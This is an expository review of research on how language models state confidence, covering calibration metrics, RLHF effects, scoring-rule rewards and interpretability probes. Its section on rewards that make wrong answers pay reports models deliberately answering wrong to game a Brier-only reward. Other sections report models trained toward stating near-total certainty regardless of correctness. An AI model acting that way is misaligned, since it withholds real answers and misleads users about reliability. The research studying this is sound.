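Models still tend to state their confidence as one of a few round, high numbers, as they did in 2023, and this causes much of the disagreement about ECE. Xiong and colleagues suggested that models copy this from the way people write about confidence. Telling GPT-3.5 that it was "a confident GPT" or "a cautious GPT" made almost no difference.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) found that GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B mostly stated confidence values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 (*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*). *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports the same pattern in three newer reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. On a set of math problems, these three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer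 than 5% of their responses, and their stated confidence was high for wrong answers too. The study cites Mei and colleagues (2025) and Cacioli (2026) for similar findings.

The effect on ECE depends almost entirely on how hard the test is. Suppose a model always states its confidence as either 95% or 85%. It states 95% for 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and 85% for the rest. Its ECE is 0.03 on a test where it gets 90% right and 0.42 on a test where it gets half right. Its AUROC is 0.60 on both tests because it assigns confidence to right and wrong answers in the same way on each.

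Stated confidence has a lower AUROC because so many answers are tied. In the example, 56% of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer have the same stated confidence. Token probabilities seldom tie, so they can separate answers that have the same stated confidence. In tests by Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, GPT-4.1 mini had an AUROC of only 0.53 and an ECE of 0.75 on grade-school math problems.

A lower ECE in a newer model may mean only that the model is right more often. In the study by Tao and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku got 42% of the questions right and had an ECE of 0.498 for stated confidence, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 78% right and had an ECE of 0.119. Adding accuracy to ECE gives nearly the same average stated confidence for both models, about 0.92 for the older and 0.90 for the newer. But AUROC rose from 0.525 to 0.755, which a gain in accuracy alone would not produce. The newer model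 was much better at stating lower confidence for the answers it got wrong.

Kim and Kang cite Dai and Wang (2026) as finding that changing the scale can change the confidence a model states. In Kim and Kang's own tests, changing the scale did not remove the effect of context. Moving to the original prompt changed the comparison with token probability by about as much when they asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 as when they asked for a probability from 0 to 1.

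### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering. Developers usually train them with rewards for correct final answers, not for accurate confidence. Yoon and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning models better express their confidence, but Mei and colleagues found that these models often remain overconfident in wrong answers.

Qwen3 makes a direct comparison possible, because users can turn its thinking mode on or off. These are the results on MMLU-Pro from Tao and colleagues:

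| Qwen3 model | Thinking | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, token | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Off | 0.587 | 0.320 | 0.363 | 0.712 | 0.572 |
| 8B | On | 0.840 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.764 | 0.785 |
| 32B | Off | 0.697 | 0.228 | 0.149 | 0.689 | 0.688 |
| 32B | On | 0.841 | 0.099 | 0.042 | 0.733 | 0.791 |
| 235B | Off | 0.728 | 0.193 | 0.190 | 0.727 | 0.704 |
| 235B | On | 0.880 | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.778 | 0.761 |

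Thinking greatly lowered the ECE of stated confidence. Tao and colleagues say that thinking improves uncertainty estimates without needing higher accuracy, but in these results accuracy rose a great deal and average stated confidence hardly changed. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the sum of accuracy and ECE was 0.907 without thinking and 0.913 with it. The model's accuracy rose enough to justify most of the confidence it was already stating.

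The improvement in ranking is better evidence that reasoning helps. The AUROC of stated confidence rose by about 0.05 in all three models, and at all but the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) of the eight sizes that Tao and colleagues tested. The AUROC of token probability rose at every size, often by more than that of stated confidence. Token probability ranked answers better than stated confidence at six of the eight sizes with thinking on, but only at the two smallest with it off.

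Some of these gains may come from how the researchers handled failed replies. They dropped any reply without a readable answer and confidence, which removed 17% of all replies on average. Reasoning models often failed because they ran out of space before finishing. If this happened mostly on hard questions, the remaining questions were easier, which would make both accuracy and calibration look better than they were.

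The comparison also covers only reasoning at the time of answering, since the same trained model produced both sets of results. DeepSeek's chat and reasoning models differ in training as well. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.112 in the chat model and 0.055 in the reasoning model, but average confidence was again about 0.90 in both. AUROC was only slightly higher in the reasoning model, at 0.776 compared with 0.757.

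### Recent commercial models

Researchers often can't repeat the comparison on the leading commercial models. Tao and colleagues reported no token scores for Claude, for OpenAI's o-series reasoning models or for the DeepSeek models, whose interface did not return valid token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers' own reports don't supply the missing results.

Independent tests of stated confidence are therefore the main evidence. Moore (2026) tested commercially available models in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. On average, the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, as one would expect if stated confidence varies less than difficulty does. Reasoning models stated their confidence in finer gradations than the others, so the clustering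 may be weakening in the newest systems.

Agreement among sampled answers can still be measured for these models. Tian and colleagues found it worse than asking for a number, but results in later studies differ. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reason through questions from five tests. Agreement among five replies had an average AUROC of 0.730 and an ECE of 0.187, compared with 0.564 and 0.250 for a single stated confidence. The several-guesses prompt had a similar ECE, 0.178, but a lower AUROC of 0.652.

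Tao and colleagues sampled ten further replies from each of seven Qwen3 models with thinking off. Agreement with the original reply had better ECE and AUROC than stated confidence at every model size. For the 32-billion-parameter model, agreement had an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.228 and 0.689 for stated confidence.

The type of task may explain why sampling did better here. Most of Tian and colleagues' questions asked for a fact that the model could recall in a few words, and a tuned model can repeat the same wrong fact in all ten replies. When the model reasons before answering, each reply can go wrong in a different place, so wrong answers agree less often. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, sampling had its largest advantage on grade-school math problems, where its AUROC was 0.927, compared with 0.548 for stated confidence.

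## Does training also distort what a model says about its confidence?

A model writes "90%" the same way it writes an answer, so training that rewards some responses over others can change the number too. RLHF and similar training usually raise the confidence a model states, whether or not its answers improve. Other rewards can bring stated confidence close to the model's accuracy, though less reliably on unfamiliar tasks.

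### Reward models favor confident responses

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two pairs of released models, one before and after PPO and the other before and after DPO. The models answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings covered much of the scale before preference training and bunched near the top afterwards.

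The researchers suspected that the reward models were the cause and tested this on RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. To each response they added a line such as "Confidence: 9", with a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same response differed only in this line, the reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher score, even if the response was bad. When the better response had the low number and the worse one had the high number, the reward models scored the worse response higher much more often than they did without the numbers.

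Preference data seldom includes confidence scores, so the reward models probably didn't learn this bias from people rating those scores. They may have learned it from a general preference for assertive writing, but the study did not test that.

A biased reward model distorts stated confidence only if training passes the bias on. Leng and colleagues checked this by training Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO, starting from versions that had been through SFT only. In one run, no prompt asked for a confidence score. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the biased reward model was also scoring the stated numbers. These are the results for Llama when it answered without reasoning first:

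| Training | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | ECE | Average confidence | TruthfulQA: accuracy | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.93 | 41.1% | 0.461 | 0.87 |
| PPO, confidence not requested | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.94 | 46.5% | 0.425 | 0.89 |
| PPO, confidence requested | 77.5% | 0.222 | 1.00 | 44.1% | 0.548 | 0.99 |
| PPO-M (corrected reward model) | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.89 | 47.0% | 0.399 | 0.87 |
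| PPO-C (corrected reward calculation) | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.82 | 44.6% | 0.349 | 0.79 |

As before, adding ECE to accuracy gives the approximate average confidence. This average hardly changed when PPO involved no confidence scores. When the reward model evaluated those scores, the language model learned to state almost complete certainty about everything, and its AUROC on CommonsenseQA fell to 0.51, close to chance.

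Ordinary PPO mostly improved calibration in Leng and colleagues' results for Llama, although they write that it made calibration worse. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of 12 comparisons (six tests, each with and without reasoning), largely because accuracy rose. The clearest evidence of distortion comes from the run in which the reward model scored the stated confidence.

The last two rows of the table are the researchers' proposed fixes, neither of which needs correct answers. PPO-M trains the reward model further, on pairs of identical responses with different confidence scores. It learns to prefer the high number on a good response and the low number on a bad one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from the response, has the reward model score what remains, and compares that score, r, with a running average of recent scores, A. If the model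 stated a confidence of s, on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

r + 2(r − A)(s − 0.5)

A response that scores one point above average therefore gains 0.8 if the model stated a confidence of 0.9 and loses 0.8 if it stated 0.1. For a response one point below average, the adjustments are reversed.

Both fixes lowered ECE and kept most of the benefit of PPO in ordinary conversation. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies scored out of 10, Llama scored 7.34 before PPO, 8.00 after it, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. But with either fix, the model's stated confidence did little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.61 across the six tests without reasoning.

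Leng and colleagues also adapted the first fix to DPO and applied it to a Mistral model. On TruthfulQA, ECE fell from 0.291 to 0.104. Further DPO on the same responses without the confidence scores lowered ECE only to 0.212, so the extra training accounted for some of the improvement.

### Higher confidence and worse calibration are different things

Higher stated confidence can improve a model's calibration if the model was underconfident to begin with. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three multiple-choice tests. Each model picked the option it found most probable and then stated the probability that this option was correct.

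Stated confidence rose after tuning in all nine comparisons. On ARC-Easy, a test of elementary science, Llama's average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%, while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%. The model went from underconfident by 33.0 points to overconfident by 8.2 points, and its ECE fell from 0.330 to 0.085. The ECE of stated confidence fell in six of the nine comparisons and rose in three.

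The ECE of token probabilities rose in all nine comparisons, which narrowed the difference from stated confidence in eight of them. Among the tuned models, token probabilities still had the lower ECE in eight comparisons and tied with stated confidence in the ninth.

These results seem to conflict with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that tuning made stated percentages worse calibrated. The findings may differ because the models rated different sets of answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked separately how likely each of the four options of an MMLU question was to be correct, so three-quarters of the rated answers were wrong. Raising confidence in every answer will almost always increase the calibration error on such a set. In Proskurina and colleagues' study, the models rated only their preferred option, which was right 57% to 85% of the time. The only combination of model and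 benchmark that appears in both studies is Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, and both found that the ECE of its stated confidence rose after tuning.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a tuned model is more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. They placed the same answer either in the model's previous reply or in the user's message, then asked how confident the model was in it. They measured confidence as P(True), a stated percentage, and a phrase from a seven-point scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how much higher each measure was when the answer appeared in the model's reply.

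| Measure | Confidence, average of six open models | ECE, average of six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.158 | +0.098 | +0.076 |
| Stated percentage | +0.181 | +0.179 | +0.112 |
| Stated phrase | +0.268 | +0.261 | +0.222 |

The bias therefore affects both stated confidence and a measure based on token probabilities, but it is larger in stated confidence. It also varies widely between models. The stated percentage rose by only 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B but by 0.354 for Qwen3 30B.

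The researchers wrote each of the four answer options, including the three wrong ones, into the model's reply or the user's message. The model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average total was about 198% to 315%, depending on the measure, for answers in the model's reply and 135% to 243% for answers in the user's message. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it must have been confident, which would be reasonable if it had chosen the answer itself.

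The effect also appeared on questions without listed options. Stated percentages were 0.101 higher for the model's own answers on grade-school math problems, 0.080 higher on TruthfulQA and 0.165 higher on a free-text version of MMLU. Some of this difference may be due to wording, since the prompt said "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. The comparison covers only tuned models, so it doesn't show that tuning created the bias. Users can easily counter the bias by pasting the model's answer into a new message and asking about it there.

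### When is honesty the best-rewarded report?

Whether a reward encourages honest confidence depends on its exact form. Suppose a model has credence p in its answer and states q. One simple rule pays q if the answer is right and charges q if it is wrong. This sounds fair, since confident mistakes cost more than hesitant ones. But the expected payment is

pq − (1 − p)q = (2p − 1)q

If the model's credence is 0.7, its expected reward for stating a confidence of q is 0.4q, which is 0.28 for stating 0.7 and 0.40 for stating 1. The model maximizes its expected reward by stating 1 whenever its credence is above 0.5 and 0 whenever it is below.

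The Brier score instead gives a penalty of (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. At a credence of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21, for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1.

| Stated confidence (credence 0.7) | Expected payment, simple rule | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

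The expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, q, and the second is zero only when q equals its credence, p. Overstating by 0.1 adds just 0.01 to the expected penalty, so training does little to discourage small exaggerations.

PPO-C resembles the simple rule. For a given response, its reward changes linearly with the stated confidence, so the best confidence to state is 1 if the response's expected score is above the running average and 0 if it's below. A model that states 0 receives exactly the running average as its reward, however bad its response is. Llama's average confidence of about 0.82 on CommonsenseQA suggests that training ended well before the model reached the optimum of stating only 0 or 1. If so, longer training could have made its calibration worse.

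### Rewarding accurate confidence

A Brier penalty alone gives a model no reason to answer correctly, so Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined it with a reward for correctness. The model receives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for its stated confidence. If it states its credence p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². An answer with a credence of 0.7 therefore receives 0.49 on average, and one with a credence of 0.3 receives 0.09. Damani and colleagues prove that the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its credence honestly. They also prove that the same approach works with any bounded proper scoring rule. It does not work with log loss, whose penalty for a confident mistake has no limit.

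They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, without a KL penalty, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. To vary how answerable the questions were, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six tests they had not trained it for, covering trivia, math, science and everyday knowledge.

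| Reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other tests: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training with the combined reward produced nearly the same accuracy on HotpotQA as rewarding correctness alone, and far better calibration. On the other tests, the ECE of 0.21 was about half the base model's but still large, so the improvement in calibration carried over only partly to other kinds of questions.

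Rewarding correctness alone lowered ECE on HotpotQA, but only because the model got more questions right. Accuracy plus ECE was 0.93 for the base model and 1.00 after training, so the trained model was stating almost complete certainty every time. It did the same on the six other tests, where accuracy barely changed and ECE therefore rose. The model had not stated any confidence during this training, so a reward can distort stated confidence without scoring it, although the distortion was smaller when Leng and colleagues ran PPO without confidence requests.

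Damani and colleagues also measured the average token probability of the final answer in the model trained on correctness alone. On HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.36, about as bad as that of stated confidence, but its AUROC was 0.72, so token probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones after the model's stated confidence had stopped doing so. They did this slightly better than the stated confidence of the model trained with the Brier penalty, though their AUROC on the other tests was only 0.60. Damani and colleagues explain the high token probabilities by noting that the model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning, so the answer's tokens are highly predictable by the time it writes them.

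The improvement came mostly from the reward, not from the prompt's instruction to think about uncertainty. Giving this instruction to the model trained on correctness alone lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the prompt of the model trained with the Brier penalty raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

Training on math problems gave a similar but weaker result. ECE was 0.26 with the correctness reward and 0.10 with the combined reward, while accuracy was almost the same (72.9% and 72.7%). On unfamiliar tests, the combined reward lowered ECE from 0.49 to 0.25 and accuracy from 52.5% to 50.9%. A short round of SFT on examples of reasoning about uncertainty lowered ECE on those tests further, to 0.18, but accuracy dropped to 43.8%.

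Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, use an algebraically equivalent reward, 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. On factual questions, training with it lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers given with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The model was still wrong almost two-thirds of the time, so this drop matters more to a user than the small gain in accuracy.

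### Training honest confidence without reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning isn't essential. *ConfTuner* describes a method that has the model answer a question, checks the answer, and then reads the probability of every number it could state from 0 to 100. The loss is the Brier penalty for each number, weighted by the probability of stating it:

loss = Σ (probability of stating i%) × (outcome − i/100)²

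The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is wrong and the model assigned probability 0.8 to stating 99% confidence and 0.2 to stating 50%, the loss is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.25, or about 0.83. The loss covers every number the model could have stated, so each example provides feedback on the whole scale. Lin and colleagues had to estimate a target confidence for each type of arithmetic question, but this method only requires checking whether each answer was right.

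The study proves that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its chance of being right. A fully trained model with a 70% chance of being right would therefore write "70%" with probability 1. This concentration does no harm here because the model's confidence is given by the number it writes, whereas the same kind of concentration on an answer makes the answer's token probability a poor measure of accuracy.

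The researchers fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on HotpotQA, then tested them on HotpotQA and four other benchmarks covering math, trivia, multi-step reasoning and common misconceptions.

| Model | HotpotQA: ECE before | ECE after | Average of four other tests: ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.254 |
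| Ministral-8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.380 | 0.210 |

Qwen improved much less than the other two models, even on the task it was trained on, so a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee good calibration after limited training. The gains on other tests were also uneven. Llama's ECE fell from 0.190 to 0.039 on trivia but only from 0.147 to 0.139 on multi-step reasoning.

### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

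Under a Brier penalty with no reward for correctness, a model can get a higher reward by answering wrong on purpose. If it has a credence of 0.7 in its best answer, giving that answer with a stated confidence of 0.7 has an expected reward of −0.21. Giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 has a reward of 0 and is perfectly calibrated.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that models do learn this. When they trained Qwen 2.5 3B with only the Brier penalty or only log loss, its accuracy fell to nearly zero on every test.

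Adding a reward for correctness helps only if it is large enough compared with the penalty. If the researchers double the Brier penalty, an honest attempt has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1). This is negative for any credence below 0.5, so the model should attempt easy questions and fail hard ones on purpose. With correctness plus log loss, the threshold is about 0.65. These are the accuracies on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, which made some of the questions much harder:

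| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected from the arithmetic. In some cases the models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On one set of math problems the doubled penalty hardly affected accuracy, and on another it reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

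Rewards that make honesty and effort optimal can still differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence. The Brier penalty treats overstating and understating confidence equally. Tan and colleagues also tested a rule that gives a reward of q, the stated confidence, for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The reward for a right answer is the same as under the simple rule, but the penalty for confident mistakes is large enough to make honesty optimal. With a credence of 0.7, stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 0.5 lowers it by only 0.05. Under the Brier penalty, either error lowers it by 0.04.

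Models' stated confidence mostly erred in the direction that their reward penalized less. Models trained on correctness alone were the most overconfident, while those trained with the Brier penalty or the steeper rule were well calibrated on one of the math sets. But training may not reach a reward's optimum, even if that optimum is provably the right one. In theory, the steeper rule gives models no incentive to answer incorrectly, yet on the harder set of math problems it lowered accuracy on the easy questions from 53.1% to 33.1%.

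### Starting habits limit what a reward can change

Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model states, and models tend to state a few high ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows why this slows learning. The push towards a number is its probability multiplied by how far its expected reward exceeds the model's average reward. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 and chooses between stating 95% and 70%. If it states 70% half the time, the push towards 70% is about 250 times stronger than if it states 70% once in a thousand replies.

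After Qwen3-8B was trained on math problems with the reward that Damani and colleagues designed, its confidence still responded too little to difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard math test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their solution, CalibSFT, gives the model a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning starts. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each training question and gave each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solved a problem 60% of the time, a right response got a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. They then fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of responses for each target. The model learned to state the target confidence for every response, but to imitate the reasoning only in correct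 ones.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Eight math tests: accuracy | ECE | Eight other tests: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 59.3% | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.469 |
| Correctness reward only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 |
| Correctness and Brier | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then correctness and Brier | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |

CalibSFT improved accuracy and calibration, and it also lowered ECE when combined with four other methods that reward accurate confidence. Without reinforcement learning, it reduced ECE to 0.142 on math tests and 0.255 on non-math tests. But AUROC on the non-math tests fell from 0.657 to 0.612, so the model stated lower confidence without its confidence becoming better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding reinforcement learning raised AUROC on those tests to 0.713.

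The same model can therefore end up with an ECE of 0.515 or 0.182 on unfamiliar questions, depending on how developers train it. RLHF alone doesn't determine the result, because the term covers many different rewards, and developers designed most of them without stated confidence in mind. Tian and colleagues found GPT-4's stated confidence fairly well calibrated, but OpenAI withheld the details of its training, so outsiders can't tell whether this calibration came from a reward for accurate confidence or was a side effect of something else.

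## What does a stated confidence draw on inside the model?

A model that writes "90%" after an answer might be repeating the answer's token probability, assessing the answer separately, or imitating how people express confidence about similar topics. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) reports that researchers have no consensus on what stated confidence represents or where it comes from. If the number only repeated the token probability, training that sharpened the token probability should raise the stated number too, whereas a separate assessment could stay accurate after such training.

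Lin and colleagues' work with GPT-3 had already provided evidence against the idea that a model's stated confidence simply repeats its token probabilities, because the stated confidence was sometimes right where the probabilities were far too low. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the average of each measure across many combinations of task, model and prompt. The two averages were weakly positively correlated in base models and almost uncorrelated (−0.005) in instruction-tuned ones. However, both averages were often near the top of the scale in the tuned models, which left little variation to correlate.

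*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from neuroscience to describe two possible sources of confidence. On a first-order account, confidence comes from the same signal that produced the choice, which for a language model means its token probabilities. On a second-order account, the system evaluates its choice using information that is at least partly separate from that signal. A second-order system can detect its own errors. For example, it could write "Almaty" with a high token probability and then give that answer a low confidence.

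### A signal just after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, a tuned model from Google, on trivia questions. They showed it a question and the answer it had given earlier, then asked it to rate its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It answered 77.4% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12.

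The researchers looked for a confidence signal in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes at each token. They focused on the line break right after the answer. A token's activations can depend only on the text up to that token, and the instruction to rate confidence came later, so any confidence signal at the line break must have formed before the model read that instruction.

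The first method was steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's activations and observing how the output changes. The pattern was the average difference between the 25 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the pattern did not just separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering also worked at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its rating, with the effect peaking later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token after the line break had no effect.

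Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. The researchers first replaced the representations of the answer's tokens with an average taken from other answers, which reduced stated confidence to the lowest phrase. They then patched the original activations back in at the line break in a single layer, and this recovered 24% of the lost confidence. Doing the same at the next token recovered none.

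A signal at the line break could still be a record of the answer's content, so the researchers tested this by swapping activations between questions. Confidence fell when a high-confidence question received the line-break activations from a low-confidence one, even though its text had not changed. Swaps between two high-confidence questions did not lower confidence.

Attention blocking stops one token from using information at another, so it can trace how confidence information moves through the model. When a short prompt asked for a confidence rating as a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the last token from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than in a control test. Blocking it from attending to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect came from earlier layers. The model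 therefore seems to gather information from the answer, store it at the line break and retrieve it when stating its confidence.

Some of the information takes other routes. With the longer ten-phrase prompt, blocking all later tokens from reading the answer changed 70% of the ratings, and blocking all of them except the line break still changed 40%. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe retrieval from storage as the dominant pathway in these tests, but not the only one.

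Another claim is that the model computes confidence automatically while answering. The evidence for this is weaker because the model was reading an earlier answer, not writing a new one. Reading and writing an answer produce the same activations only if the preceding text is the same. Here the prompt began with a statement that the model would see one of its earlier answers, which may have hinted that an evaluation would follow.

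### Is the signal more than token probability?

A model computes its probabilities for the first token of an answer from its activations at the token just before it. If stated confidence were a direct readout of those probabilities, changing those activations should change the stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues steered the activations, patched them and replaced them with an average, and none of these changes affected the stated confidence. This is evidence against a direct readout, but at later tokens the model can attend to both the question and the answer, so it could still compute afterwards how probable the answer was.

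To test this possibility, the researchers calculated the mean, minimum, maximum and variance of the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens, and recorded the values for the first and last tokens. Together these six measures explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

The six measures all describe the exact wording of the answer. They leave out the total probability of giving that answer in any wording, which might explain more of the variance. The extra 38% could also reflect the topic or how obscure the question is, rather than an assessment of the answer, since activations at the line break probably carry information about both.

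Even with the additional information, stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones better than the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens did. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the log-probability. This is compatible with a second-order account, since a separate assessment can be less accurate than the signal behind the original choice. The assessment can also be biased. Kumaran and colleagues point out that people often become more confident in an option because they chose it. Similarly, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found higher confidence when an answer appeared to be the model's own.

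Tests on other models gave mostly similar results. The line break also mattered in Gemma on math and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, though steering had a weaker effect in Qwen. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, patching and swapping at the line break worked, but replacing the activations there with an average had no effect. The model's written reasoning also carried information about confidence, especially near the end, and was probably another source for its stated confidence.

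### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the model

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models contain accurate information about their chances of success but do not use it when stating their confidence. They tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

One study trained linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a model's activations. The first probe was trained to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, using activations from the end of the question, before the model had written anything. For the Qwen2.5-7B base model, its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. Another probe was trained to predict the confidence the model stated when asked whether it could solve a problem, without solving it.

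Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the Qwen base model, the cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions was below 0.04 in every layer.

This is less decisive than it sounds, because probes with perpendicular directions can still agree. Suppose one probe uses only the first number in the activations and the other uses only the second. Their directions are perpendicular, but the probes will agree if the two numbers rise and fall together from question to question. The result also depends on how researchers define the directions. When Miao and Ungar instead subtracted the average activations for low-scoring questions from those for high-scoring ones, the cosine reached 0.26.

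Miao and Ungar ran a more convincing test by removing the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. A probe for stated confidence still explained 96% to 99% as much variance as before. Stated confidence in this model therefore seems to depend very little on the information that predicts accuracy, at least in a form that linear probes can detect.

When Miao and Ungar prompted the model for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell to −0.63. They conclude that reasoning interferes with stated confidence. But they asked for the rating first and took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason. The change may come from the instruction to solve the problem rather than from reasoning itself.

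They then used the accuracy probe to correct stated confidence. For each question, they took the probe's prediction as the target and steered the model along a confidence direction by an amount that should make its stated number match. To get that direction, they told the model to be more or less cautious about the same question. On a set of math problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

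Miao and Ungar call the original errors a failure to read out what the model knows. Their correction shows that the activations contain enough information to predict success, but not that the model has its own estimate of success. They trained the probe on measured accuracy, so it could be using a problem's topic or length, as an outside forecaster might.

### Does the stated number depend on the answer?

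Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, found that Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B mostly give similar confidence to different answers to the same question. If the models assessed their answers, the confidence should often differ. For each trivia question, the researchers collected up to 30 answers from a model and compared the probabilities it gave to each possible confidence rating across those answers. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. Most values were close to zero for both models.

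Seo and colleagues count two confidence distributions as similar if their divergence is at most 0.1, but the average ratings can still differ noticeably. Suppose a model rates one answer 9 with probability 0.9 and another answer 9 with probability 0.6, and otherwise rates each 5. The average ratings are 8.6 and 7.4, yet the divergence is only 0.06. The results therefore show that confidence depends weakly on the answer, not that it is independent of the answer.

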